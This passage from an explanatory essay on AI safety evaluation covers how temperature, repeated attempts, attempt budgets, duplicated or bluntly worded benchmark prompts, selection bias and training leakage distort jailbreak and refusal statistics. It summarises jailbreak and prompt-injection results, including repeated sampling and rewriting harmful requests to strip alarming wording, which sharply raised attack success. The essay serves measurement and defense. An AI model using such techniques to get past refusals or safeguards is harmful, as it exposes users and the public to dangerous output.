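A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model's words are chosen. At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model's first word determines whether it refuses, and at temperature 1 it begins a refusal 90% of the time and a harmful answer 10% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and the harm rate falls to 1.2%. At temperature 2, they become 3 to 1 and the harm rate rises to 25%. At temperature 0, also known as greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable word, so this prompt never produces a harmful answer.

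Greedy decoding is the dominant setup in jailbreak research, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). It is convenient and its results are mostly repeatable, but chatbots usually sample their words to avoid stilted text. A tester who used greedy decoding on the prompt above would record a refusal on every run, while one user in ten received a harmful answer at temperature 1. If the harmful answer instead had a probability of 60%, greedy decoding would produce it every time and make the model look worse than it is. But a model that refuses most harmful requests has far more prompts like the one above, so greedy decoding mostly hides harm.

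Attackers gain a lot from the randomness that tests using greedy decoding leave out. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling to existing jailbreak methods and raised their success rates by up to 37%.

Larsen measured how much ordinary randomness changes refusals when the prompts stay the same. The experiment used 876 harmful prompts, four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), four temperatures from 0 to 1, and five random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices) at each temperature. Another model labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. Many of these prompts switched only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal,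 the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The five seeds produced different labels on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Decoding at temperature 0 is greedy, so the labels should always match, but small rounding differences in parallel computation change some responses, and the judge sometimes labels identical responses differently. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

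The 98.7% figure shows only that the greedy result is repeatable. People who use a chatbot at temperature 1 do not receive the greedy result, so the figure does not justify testing at temperature 0. The majority label is also a lenient standard for safety, because it counts a prompt as refused even when two of five seeds produce a harmful answer.

Most of the unstable prompts were not the most dangerous ones. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 of 20 runs in agreement, while all 15 self-harm requests had at least 16. Larsen tested no large models, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems is still unknown.

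### When one response per prompt is enough

Larsen calls single-response testing unreliable, which is right for classifying individual prompts. But one response per prompt is the most efficient way to estimate the average harm rate. If the tester samples at the temperature used in deployment, some prompts will produce a rare failure and others will fail to produce a common one, and these errors cancel on average.

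Suppose a tester can afford R responses and draws m of them from each of R/m prompts. The variance of the estimated harm rate is

(mV + W) / R,

where V is the variance of the harm probability from prompt to prompt, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single response to a prompt with harm probability p. The total is smallest when m is 1. For example, if one prompt in ten has a harm probability of 10% and the rest have none, drawing ten responses per prompt makes the standard error about a third larger than spending the same budget on ten times as many prompts.

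Evaluators can use the average harm rate to predict how many harmful responses a million ordinary requests will produce, but not whether someone who wants a particular harmful answer will eventually get it.

### From one try to many

The formula for a clean result also applies to K independent tries at one prompt. If each try draws a harmful response with probability p, all K fail to do so with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so the chance of at least one harmful response is

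1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after 10 tries, 63% after 100, and the 98% mentioned earlier after 392. When Kp is small, the chance is close to Kp, so doubling the number of tries roughly doubles it. An attacker needs about 0.7/p tries for an even chance of success, which is 69 tries when p is 1% and 693 when p is 0.1%.

For a whole test set, the many-try success rate is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ over all the prompts, and it depends on how the probabilities are spread. Three hypothetical models with the same 1% harm rate per try show how much:

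| How the 1% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| One prompt in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One prompt in a hundred always draws harm, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who sends each prompt once cannot tell these models apart, even with a million prompts, because all three give harmful responses to about 1% of them. Sending each prompt twice reveals the difference, because a prompt that got a harmful response the first time will get another 1% of the time from the first model, 10% of the time from the second and every time from the third.

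Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this dependence on spread into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-prompt probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The share of harmful requests that resist all of N tries is then approximately

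[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Only α affects how fast this share shrinks. A small α means that many requests have probabilities very close to zero. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many tries will cut the resisting share tenfold, but if α is 0.1, they will cut it by only 37%.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate over 1,000 tries. A naive forecast, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, was off by 12 percentage points on average. It was too low in eleven cases and exact in the twelfth, where every request had succeeded. In the worst case, it predicted 65% when the true rate was 88%. Fitting the beta distribution cut the average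 error to 1.7 points.

The naive forecast fails because it treats zero observed successes as zero probability of success. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per try has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 tries. The naive forecast would then be that it never succeeds, although its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries is 86%.

The fitted values of α and β hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. The formulas also assume that tries are independent. The forecasts of Feng and colleagues are therefore reasonable for an attacker who simply keeps trying, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formulas predict.

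### Published comparisons with unequal numbers of tries

The 392 tries come from the comparison by Huang and colleagues described earlier, which gave the rival method only one. Chouldechova and colleagues traced the 392 to eight responses under each of 49 settings for temperature and similar controls. The rival method refined each prompt over 500 steps, but Huang and colleagues tested only the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have counted the rival method as successful if any of 392 intermediate versions worked.

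They then repeated the experiment to find out whether the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable, as the original study had concluded. They used the same 100 prompts and two chat versions of Llama 2, a model family that Meta released in 2023, and drew 49 responses to each prompt under every setting. For the larger model, the success rate per try stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. (In the smaller model, the rate per try also rose somewhat.)

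The explanation lies in the spread. At low temperatures, most prompts almost always succeed or almost never do, so further tries add little. At higher temperatures, many of the prompts that used to succeed do so less often, while others move from practically zero to a small positive probability. These changes roughly cancel in the average. Over 49 tries, however, even a 5% chance per try becomes a 92% chance of at least one success. Larsen's data fit this account, because the share of fully compliant responses was lowest at temperature 1, where labels changed most. (Larsen suspects that some of those responses were too incoherent to count as compliance.)

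Chouldechova and colleagues also ran a test with the 160 prompts they had examined for harmfulness, which come from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, that study reported a success rate of 31% for the unaltered prompts, with one response each, and 88% for the best jailbreak. Most of the other methods scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered prompt 50 times at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the prompts produced at least one response that counted as harmful.

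On this evidence, repeating the prompt without a jailbreak was nearly enough to get most of the harmful answers, although a reader of the original figures could conclude that they required a clever jailbreak. The comparison with 0.88 is loose because the two studies used different judges, many of the 160 prompts are not clearly harmful, and temperature 2.0 is twice the highest value that Huang and colleagues tried. The models date from 2023, so none of these rates describes a current system. Repeated tries still raise the chance of at least one harmful answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a many-try success rate for a new jailbreak show that it beats plain repetition.

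Readers usually cannot correct such comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They ran new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyze.

### Attempt budgets and tests of defenses

The attempt budget, the number of tries a tester allows for each harmful goal, matters just as much when testing a defense. Suppose a new safeguard cuts the success probability of every attack from 10% to 1% per try. With one try, the attack success rate falls from 10% to 1%. With ten tries it falls from 65% to 10%, and with 392 tries it falls only from practically 100% to 98%. The safeguard makes an attacker need 100 tries on average instead of 10, which may be worth having, but reporting only the one-try result would suggest that it prevents most attacks.

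The number of tries allowed can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published jailbreak methods under the same limit on responses from the tested model. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method had a success rate of 60.5% with five tries per request, compared with 43.5% for another, but with 100 tries the second method led by 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that the weaker of two methods on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. A developer who picks the strongest attack after only a few tries may therefore defend against one that is not the strongest when users can try many times.

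Allowing many tries does not help if the attack is unsuited to the model. In a comparison by He and colleagues, one method failed on all 200 requests against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 100 tries at each. Another method succeeded on 97% of the same requests within the same limit, so the first method's 20,000 failed tries were not good evidence that the model was safe, despite the large sample.

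He and colleagues recommend that testers publish a curve showing the success rate at every budget up to the maximum, and count each generated response as a try even when several come from one request. Beyer and colleagues, in their critique of safety evaluations, ask researchers to hold either the budget or the success rate constant when they compare attacks. Most papers report only the settings that give the highest success rate for the resources available, without showing what fewer tries would have achieved.

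#### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many developers test a defense against a fixed list of known jailbreak prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defenses with attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers reached success rates above 90% against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

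Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that a fixed list of prompts is the wrong test for a security claim. The prompts on such a list worked against some earlier model when they were published. A developer can block them without removing the weakness behind them, and an attacker who sees one version fail will write another. Computer security researchers have long assumed an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. Repeating the old prompts does not solve this problem, because each may have almost no chance of working even when a new prompt would be likely to succeed.

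The re-tests show that these defenses can fail against a determined attacker with considerable resources, but not how much effort each failure takes. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure this, and that their rates are not necessarily comparable between defenses. A defense that an expert can break may still stop most casual users, but a developer who wants to claim this should report the rate together with how much effort the attacker was allowed.

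### System cards that report repeated attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that a model processes for its user, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can plant many versions and needs only one to work.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, breaks down attack success rates by number of attempts, environment and whether extra safeguards are active. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

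These numbers also show that some targets were more vulnerable than others. About a fifth of them withstood all 200 attempts, whereas if every independent attempt had the same 17.8% chance of success against every target, the success rate would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. A reader who had only the single-attempt rate could not have known whether the 200-attempt rate was closer to 18% or to 100%.

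Two months later, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of its results, attacks on the model in a test with 19 scenarios had a 0.1% success rate after one attempt and a rate still near zero after 100. The second result is more reassuring because a 0.1% chance spread evenly over all targets would have grown to about 10% in 100 independent attempts.

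### Can providers block repeated tries?

A provider can object that nobody gets 392 unrestricted tries at its model. Among the obstacles, He and colleagues list rate limits, abuse detection and account suspension, which is why they treat access to the model as the scarce resource in their comparison. Beyer and colleagues also note that a provider could filter out a long series of very similar prompts.

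Blocking can make a large difference. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that after each failed try the provider blocks the account with probability d. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

p / (p + d − pd).

With p at 1% and no blocking, at least one of 392 tries succeeds 98% of the time. If each failed try has a 10% chance of getting the account blocked, the attacker's chance of success falls to 9%, and planning more tries doesn't raise it. If the chance of a block is 1%, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. A developer with good monitoring can therefore reasonably consider a 392-try success rate too pessimistic.

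But this protection covers less than the objection suggests. An attacker with ten accounts raises the 9% to about 62%. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with no provider watching. Monitoring also does little against users who need only a few tries. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant response in 20 runs, about 13% of the total. For half of these, a user would need two tries or fewer on average to get such a response. (This leaves out combinations where the model complies too rarely to show up in 20 runs.) And when hundreds of people each send the same request once, no single account looks suspicious, but one of them may well get the harmful answer.

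A developer who relies on blocking should test it by running the repeated attempts against the complete system and reporting how many the attacker made before losing access. The developer should not assume that blocking works, because the safeguards in the Opus 4.6 test lowered the 200-attempt success rate by only about a quarter.

Another objection is that many-try rates can make a model look less safe than it is. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe model will appear to give harmful responses to 98% of requests after 392 tries at each. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking flagged responses by hand, especially in tests with many tries.

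## Prompt sets that repeat themselves or are too easy to refuse

A tester needs many different prompts to learn how a model handles harmful requests in general, because drawing many responses to one prompt only shows how the model handles that prompt. One of the best-known public sets contains far fewer distinct prompts than its size suggests. Public prompts are also often easier to refuse than those a capable attacker would write.

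### Near-duplicate prompts

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, searched for near-duplicates in AdvBench and in the 200 standard prompts of HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, then scored the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. In AdvBench, more than 45% of prompts had a similarity of 0.95 or higher to at least one other prompt, and more than 11% had an almost identical match at 0.99.

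Prompts on one theme are always somewhat alike, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on samples of grade-school math problems. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench prompts had no near-copy, compared with nearly 94% of the math problems. HarmBench did much better, with 16% of its prompts having a near-copy at that threshold, but this was still more than four times the share among the math problems.

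Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies in AdvBench, using a similarity threshold of 0.9, and only 207 of the 520 prompts remained. If a model always treated near-copies alike, finding no harmful responses across all 520 prompts would be no stronger evidence of safety than finding none across those 207. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate would then be 1.4% instead of 0.57%.

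#### The design effect

In practice, near-copies tend to get the same verdict but do not always do so. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. A survey of ten people in each of 52 villages is less informative than a survey of 520 people in separate villages, because neighbors resemble each other. Kaur applies the correction to families of benchmark prompts that share a template. If the average family has m prompts, the design effect is

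1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information. The correlation ρ is 0 if the verdict on one prompt is no guide to the verdicts on the rest of its family, and 1 if all prompts in a family always get the same verdict.

Kaur's illustrative ρ of 0.1 is a strong dependence when harms are rare. At an overall harm rate of 1%, if one prompt in a family draws a harmful response, each of the others has about an 11% chance of doing so.

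For a clean result on 520 prompts, the consequences are:

| Structure of the 520 prompts (ρ = 0.1) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit, simple method | 95% upper limit, beta-binomial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| Families of 10 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.82% |
| Families of 25 | 3.4 | 153 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The simple method puts the effective sample size into the formula for a clean result, which Kaur describes as a rough approximation. The beta-binomial method gives each family its own harm probability, drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, the upper limit rises less under the beta-binomial method than under the simple one, but it still doubles with families of 25.

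Similar prompts also make it harder to compare models. To distinguish a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate, a tester needs roughly 3,679 independent prompts per model. That number rises to about 7,000 if the prompts come in families of 10 similar ones, and to about 12,500 with families of 25.

A tester can estimate ρ from how often prompts in the same family get the same verdict. If the model never fails, every verdict is the same, so the tester can't estimate ρ this way and has to take a value from a similar model that sometimes failed. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found none that reported the dependence between observations.

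Duplicates make an estimate less certain, but they bias it only if the repeated requests are easier or harder to refuse than the rest. Suppose 100 of 520 prompts are versions of one request that a model always refuses, and the model's harm rate on the other 420 is 5%. The harm rate over all 520 prompts is then 4%, while counting the repeated request once gives 5%. Golchin and Wetter warn that repetition of this kind can inflate safety scores. Repeating a request that the model handles badly would lower them.

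Running several benchmarks does not necessarily help, because they often share prompts, and clean results on overlapping sets are not independent evidence. StrongREJECT takes 25 of its 313 prompts directly from AdvBench. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 public safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their entries from older ones.

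#### Counting prompts or responses

Several responses to the same prompt also form a family. This affects the 2023 report on Claude 2, in which the model gave five responses to each of 328 prompts and failed on 4 of the prompts. Kaur calculates that the failure rate, counted by prompt, has an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

The share of harmful responses is much less certain. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to Kaur, Anthropic noted that the model failed in about half of its responses to one of the four prompts, so the true share lies between those extremes. A careless reader might divide the 4 failed prompts by the 1,640 responses and calculate an upper limit of about 0.6%, a fifth of the correct limit for prompts.

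### Alarming wording

Golchin and Wetter also found that the most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench include "steal sensitive information," "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught." They argue that people with bad intentions rarely state them so openly, and that a model can refuse such prompts because of their wording rather than the harm they involve.

To test this, they rewrote the prompts to remove the alarming wording while keeping the harmful intent, and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. The average attack success rates were:

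| Prompt set | Prompts used | Original wording | Alarming wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, near-copies removed | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT, AdvBench prompts removed | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The StrongREJECT result matters because Golchin and Wetter developed their method on the other two sets, so they had not fitted it to these prompts. (They also let the rewriting model revise its failed attempts over several rounds, which raised the rates to between 90% and 100%. Those figures give the attacker more tries, so they are not comparable with the first column.)

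Scores on the original prompts also poorly predicted which models would resist the rewritten, less obvious ones. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of harmful responses rose from 0% on the original prompts to 95.65% on the rewritten ones, the highest of the ten models. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.5%, tied for the lowest, to 89%, again the highest.

#### Did the rewritten prompts keep the harmful intent?

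If the rewriting turned harmful requests into harmless ones, the models were right to answer and the high rates mean little. To guard against this, Golchin and Wetter counted a response to a rewritten prompt as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical in the real world. They also instructed the judge to rate a response as safer if the rewritten prompt had lost the original intent. Responses to the original prompts only had to be unsafe to count, so in this respect the scoring was stricter for the rewritten prompts.

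However, one AI model, GPT-5.1, both rewrote the prompts and judged the responses. If it misunderstood what made a request harmful, it could have made the same mistake in both steps. Three human experts checked 100 responses, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict on safety for 90 of them, compared with an average agreement of 82% between the experts themselves. But Golchin and Wetter note that one verdict was much more common than the other in this sample, so even a judge that always gave the common verdict would agree with the experts most of the time. The experts also rated responses rather than comparing each rewritten prompt with its original.

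These doubts are more about how large the increase was than whether it occurred. Even if half of the successes on AdvBench came from prompts that had lost their harmful intent, the success rate would still be about 44%, eleven times the original figure.

The cause of the increase is less clear. The rewriting changed more than the alarming words, and Golchin and Wetter present it as a jailbreak method as well as a test of datasets. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of changing those words from that of the other changes. Developers' training on the public prompts could also have produced part of the increase. It is safest to read the two columns as a refusal test and a jailbreak test with the same goals. The low rates in the refusal test were probably correct for people who ask bluntly, but they did not measure what someone who asks less bluntly could obtain.

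Golchin and Wetter did not collect requests from real attackers, so their claim that attackers avoid alarming wording rests on plausibility and earlier security research. It may hold for a careful fraudster but not for a person in crisis who asks directly about suicide. They also did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained specifically to resist jailbreaks.

Evaluators can address this problem by deliberately writing several versions of each request. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to differently worded requests with the same meaning. The versions would still count as one family for the effective sample size, but they would show whether refusals depend on the wording.

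### Prompts unlike those of real users

Public prompt sets differ from real requests in form as well as wording. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common ones are mostly short, single messages in English. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets on safety, broadly defined to include social bias, and found that 113 were only in English. Researchers wrote about half of the datasets by hand, usually for their own publications, and very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Language models wrote all the entries in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023.

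Testing only in English makes a model look safer than it is if the model refuses less reliably in other languages. Beyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers need to collect safety data for each language separately. Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 0.5% of harmful requests in English and 3% of those in other languages, and 40% of harmful requests are in other languages. Its overall rate is 1.5%, three times what an English-only test would find.

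Developers have partly fixed these problems in their own tests. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1's refusals in seven languages, and it reports results for single messages and longer conversations separately for Claude Opus 5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), before launching GPT-5.4 the company replaced a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT with one in which attackers adapt and escalate over a conversation. The criticism therefore applies most to the public prompt sets, which outside researchers still need to compare models and defenses.

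#### A comparison with 9,089 real queries

Kaur measured how far AdvBench and HarmBench are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 when measured by word frequencies and 0.19 when measured by a language model's representation of meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.06 on both measures.

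This result is less damaging than it may seem. Most people use chatbots for harmless purposes, so any set of harmful requests should look different from ordinary queries, however well chosen. Kaur acknowledges this limit. The comparison shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, but they could still be close to the requests that real attackers send. To check, researchers would need a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none that is public and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with public chat collections and manually selecting the conversations in which users sought harmful information.

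Developers can test models on their own traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the new model's responses might violate its harassment policy. On a separate set of difficult harassment prompts, 17.8% of responses were unsafe, a rate about 300 times higher.

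Both figures can be right, because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. The first is relevant to how much harassment the model would produce in use, and the second to how it handles difficult requests. OpenAI cautions that its estimates from real traffic are experimental and sometimes have significant biases. The estimates also describe past users, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of misuse.

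### Undocumented subsets

Researchers often use only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues found studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how they chose them. Some researchers use fewer prompts to reduce computation, since one well-known automated jailbreak method runs the model 256,000 times per prompt by default. Others want to focus on harder prompts or remove bad ones.

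Small subsets give imprecise estimates. If a model gives no harmful responses to 40 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 7.2%, compared with 1.9% for 159 prompts. Comparisons of high success rates are also imprecise. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. If a competing attack succeeds 55% of the time, there is little reason to prefer it based on this test.

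If a paper does not explain how it chose a subset of prompts, readers cannot rule out selection bias, which a confidence interval does not cover. Suppose a model fails on 20 of the 520 prompts in a set. A random subset of 50 will miss all 20 about 13% of the time, and a researcher could also leave them out by selecting prompts that seem clear or typical. Readers who see zero failures on 50 unidentified prompts cannot tell whether the model is safe, the draw was lucky, or the selection was biased. They also could not tell if a subset of unusually hard prompts had made the model look worse than it is.

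Small subsets also save less effort than they appear to. To compare fairly with the published result, researchers have to rerun every competing method on the same prompts, if they can find out which prompts were used. Beyer and colleagues recommend using the full set or, where that is impractical, a small subset that the dataset's creators have fixed in advance.

### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

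Some test sets consist of prompts on which an earlier model failed. These sets are useful for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems. But they favor new models over old ones, even when the new models are no safer.

Suppose a developer sends 10,000 prompts to a model once each. For 100 of them the probability of a harmful response is 90%, and for the other 9,900 it is 1%. The model will fail on about 189 prompts, 90 from the first group and 99 from the second. The developer keeps these 189 as a test set, so the model's recorded harm rate on it is 100%. An identical copy of the model would then fail on about 81 of the 90 high-risk prompts and only one of the 99 others, a harm rate of 43%. The developer could report that harmful responses had fallen by more than half, although the model hadn't changed.

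This is an example of regression to the mean. When people select cases for their extreme results, some of those results were due to luck, and the luck usually does not repeat. The expected harm rate when an identical model takes the test is

p̄ + V/p̄,

where p̄ is the average harm rate on the original prompts and V is the variance of the harm probability from prompt to prompt. If every prompt is equally risky, V is zero and the rate drops all the way back to p̄. If each prompt either always or never draws a harmful response, the rate stays at 100% and there is no false improvement.

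The developer can remove this error by sending the selected prompts to the old model again and discarding the responses used for selection. In the example, both copies would then score about 43%.

Even with new responses, the new model keeps a second advantage because the prompts were chosen from the old model's failures. Suppose two models each fail every time on 1% of all prompts, and the prompts one fails on are unrelated to those the other fails on. On a test set built from the first model's failures, the first model has a harm rate of 100% and the second about 1%, although they are equally safe overall. A set built from the second model's failures would reverse the result. A fair comparison needs prompts chosen without regard to how either model responded, or chosen from both models' failures in the same way.

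#### Test sets in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's models had reached nearly perfect scores on earlier tests, so the company built its main refusal test from cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI describes this test in its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI takes the older models' scores from their latest versions and notes that these may differ slightly from the scores at launch. This suggests it runs the older models again, which would remove the effect of luck if it draws new responses. The older models could still be at a disadvantage because the prompts target their particular weaknesses.

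The scores in the GPT-5.5 card do not show a large advantage for the newest model. GPT-5.1, the oldest of the four models listed, had the lowest score in seven of nine categories, which is what either real progress or prompt selection would produce. But GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six categories. OpenAI considers the two models about equal and reports that most of the declines are not statistically significant. If prompt selection favored GPT-5.5, the declines deserve more attention than they would on a neutral set.

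The same card reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. Here too, the size of the improvement depends on the baseline, because an older model would not repeat every flagged error if it answered again. A fair comparison needs new responses from both models.

For GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak test, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. This helps show whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage because the attackers had targeted them.

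### Harmless prompts labeled as harmful

Prompt selection can also make models look less safe than they are. The 160 prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues examined are meant to violate developers' usage policies, with ten for each of 16 kinds of rules. In some categories, including adult content, models complied with 80% to 94% of the prompts without any jailbreak. But one of the adult-content prompts asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and another asks how adult performers manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the policies that forbids answering either.

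The study that introduced these prompts also reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading, because only one of the ten political prompts clearly breaks the policy. A model that refused that prompt and answered the other nine would have a measured attack success rate of 90%.

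AdvBench has a milder version of the problem. According to Beyer and colleagues, it includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, which some developers may choose to let their models answer. They recommend including only content that most or all developers consider harmful.

Although mislabeled prompts raise the measured harm rate, they can hide the fact that a new model is less safe. Suppose 30% of the prompts in a set are harmless and every model answers them. If a new model's harm rate on the truly harmful prompts doubles from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises only from 33.5% to 37%, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise. Mislabeled prompts also make a model look safer when it refuses legitimate questions.

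Developers have a reason to look for such mistakes when a score is disappointing. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. That explanation may well be correct, and publishing the original score alongside it was good practice. But a developer who investigates only bad scores will find the errors that exaggerate harm and miss the ones that conceal it. The developer could avoid this by having reviewers check a random sample of prompts and verdicts from every category, including those with perfect scores.

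## Leakage: models trained on the test or able to recognise it

Even varied and correctly labelled prompts can give a misleading score if information about the test has reached the model. Test prompts, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data, or a developer can train a defence against the same attack that the test uses. A developer can also use a safety measure as a training signal, which teaches the model to score well on that measure. A model can also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the prompts.

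### Test prompts in the training data

Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite the public prompt sets AdvBench or HarmBench, or the main sets derived from them. The web text used to train models probably includes some of these prompts, and developers may also add them to safety training deliberately. A developer who removes AdvBench from the training data but keeps a newer set built on it still trains on some of AdvBench's prompts.

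Training on a harmful request is not an error in itself. If the model learns to refuse that request and everything like it, it has become safer. The score misleads when the model improves more on the leaked prompts than on other requests of the same kind. If a share c of the test prompts has leaked, the measured harm rate is

c × h₁ + (1 − c) × h₀,

where h₁ is the harm rate on leaked prompts and h₀ the rate on prompts the model has not seen. With 60% of prompts leaked, a harm rate of 0.2% on those and 4% on the rest, the test shows 1.7%. If every prompt has leaked, it shows 0.2%, a twentieth of the rate that new requests would produce.

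In a dangerous-capability test, however, leakage usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model can solve 30% of hacking tasks it has not seen, and a test of 100 tasks includes 20 whose solutions were in its training data. If it solves all 20 of those, it will solve about 44 tasks in total, and a developer who relies on that score will be too cautious.

There are two exceptions. If leakage inflated an older model's score but not a newer model's, the increase in capability between them looks too small. If the questions leak into safety training, the model learns to refuse them, and a score that counts refusals as failures will understate its capability.

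#### Measuring the effect of leaked prompts

Testers can measure leakage directly by writing new prompts that are as difficult as the public ones and comparing the harm rates on the two sets. This needs a reasonably large set of new prompts. If a model fails on 2 of 500 public prompts and 20 of 500 new ones, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than one time in 8,000. With the same rates but only 50 prompts in each set, the tester would expect about 0 failures on the public prompts and 2 on the new ones, and chance alone would put two failures in the same set about half the time.

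The rewriting experiment by Golchin and Wetter, described earlier, comes close to this design. But its gaps of 69 to 85 percentage points between original and rewritten prompts do not measure leakage, because the rewritten prompts were also better disguised. To isolate leakage, a tester would need new prompts as blunt as the originals.

The experiment raises the possibility that a model has learned the style of the public prompts without memorizing their text. Golchin and Wetter argue that the same kind of wording affects developers' internal safety tests and safety training. If so, a developer could delete every public prompt from the training data and still have a model that refuses mainly because of how a request is worded. A secret test set written in the same style would not reveal the problem.

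Another approach is to test on a kind of request that safety training left out. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking how well a model's refusals carry over to languages its safety training did not cover. A much lower refusal rate in those languages would indicate that the model had learned to respond to the training examples more than to the harm they involve, although a weaker grasp of the languages could also contribute.

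### Defenses trained against the attack in the test

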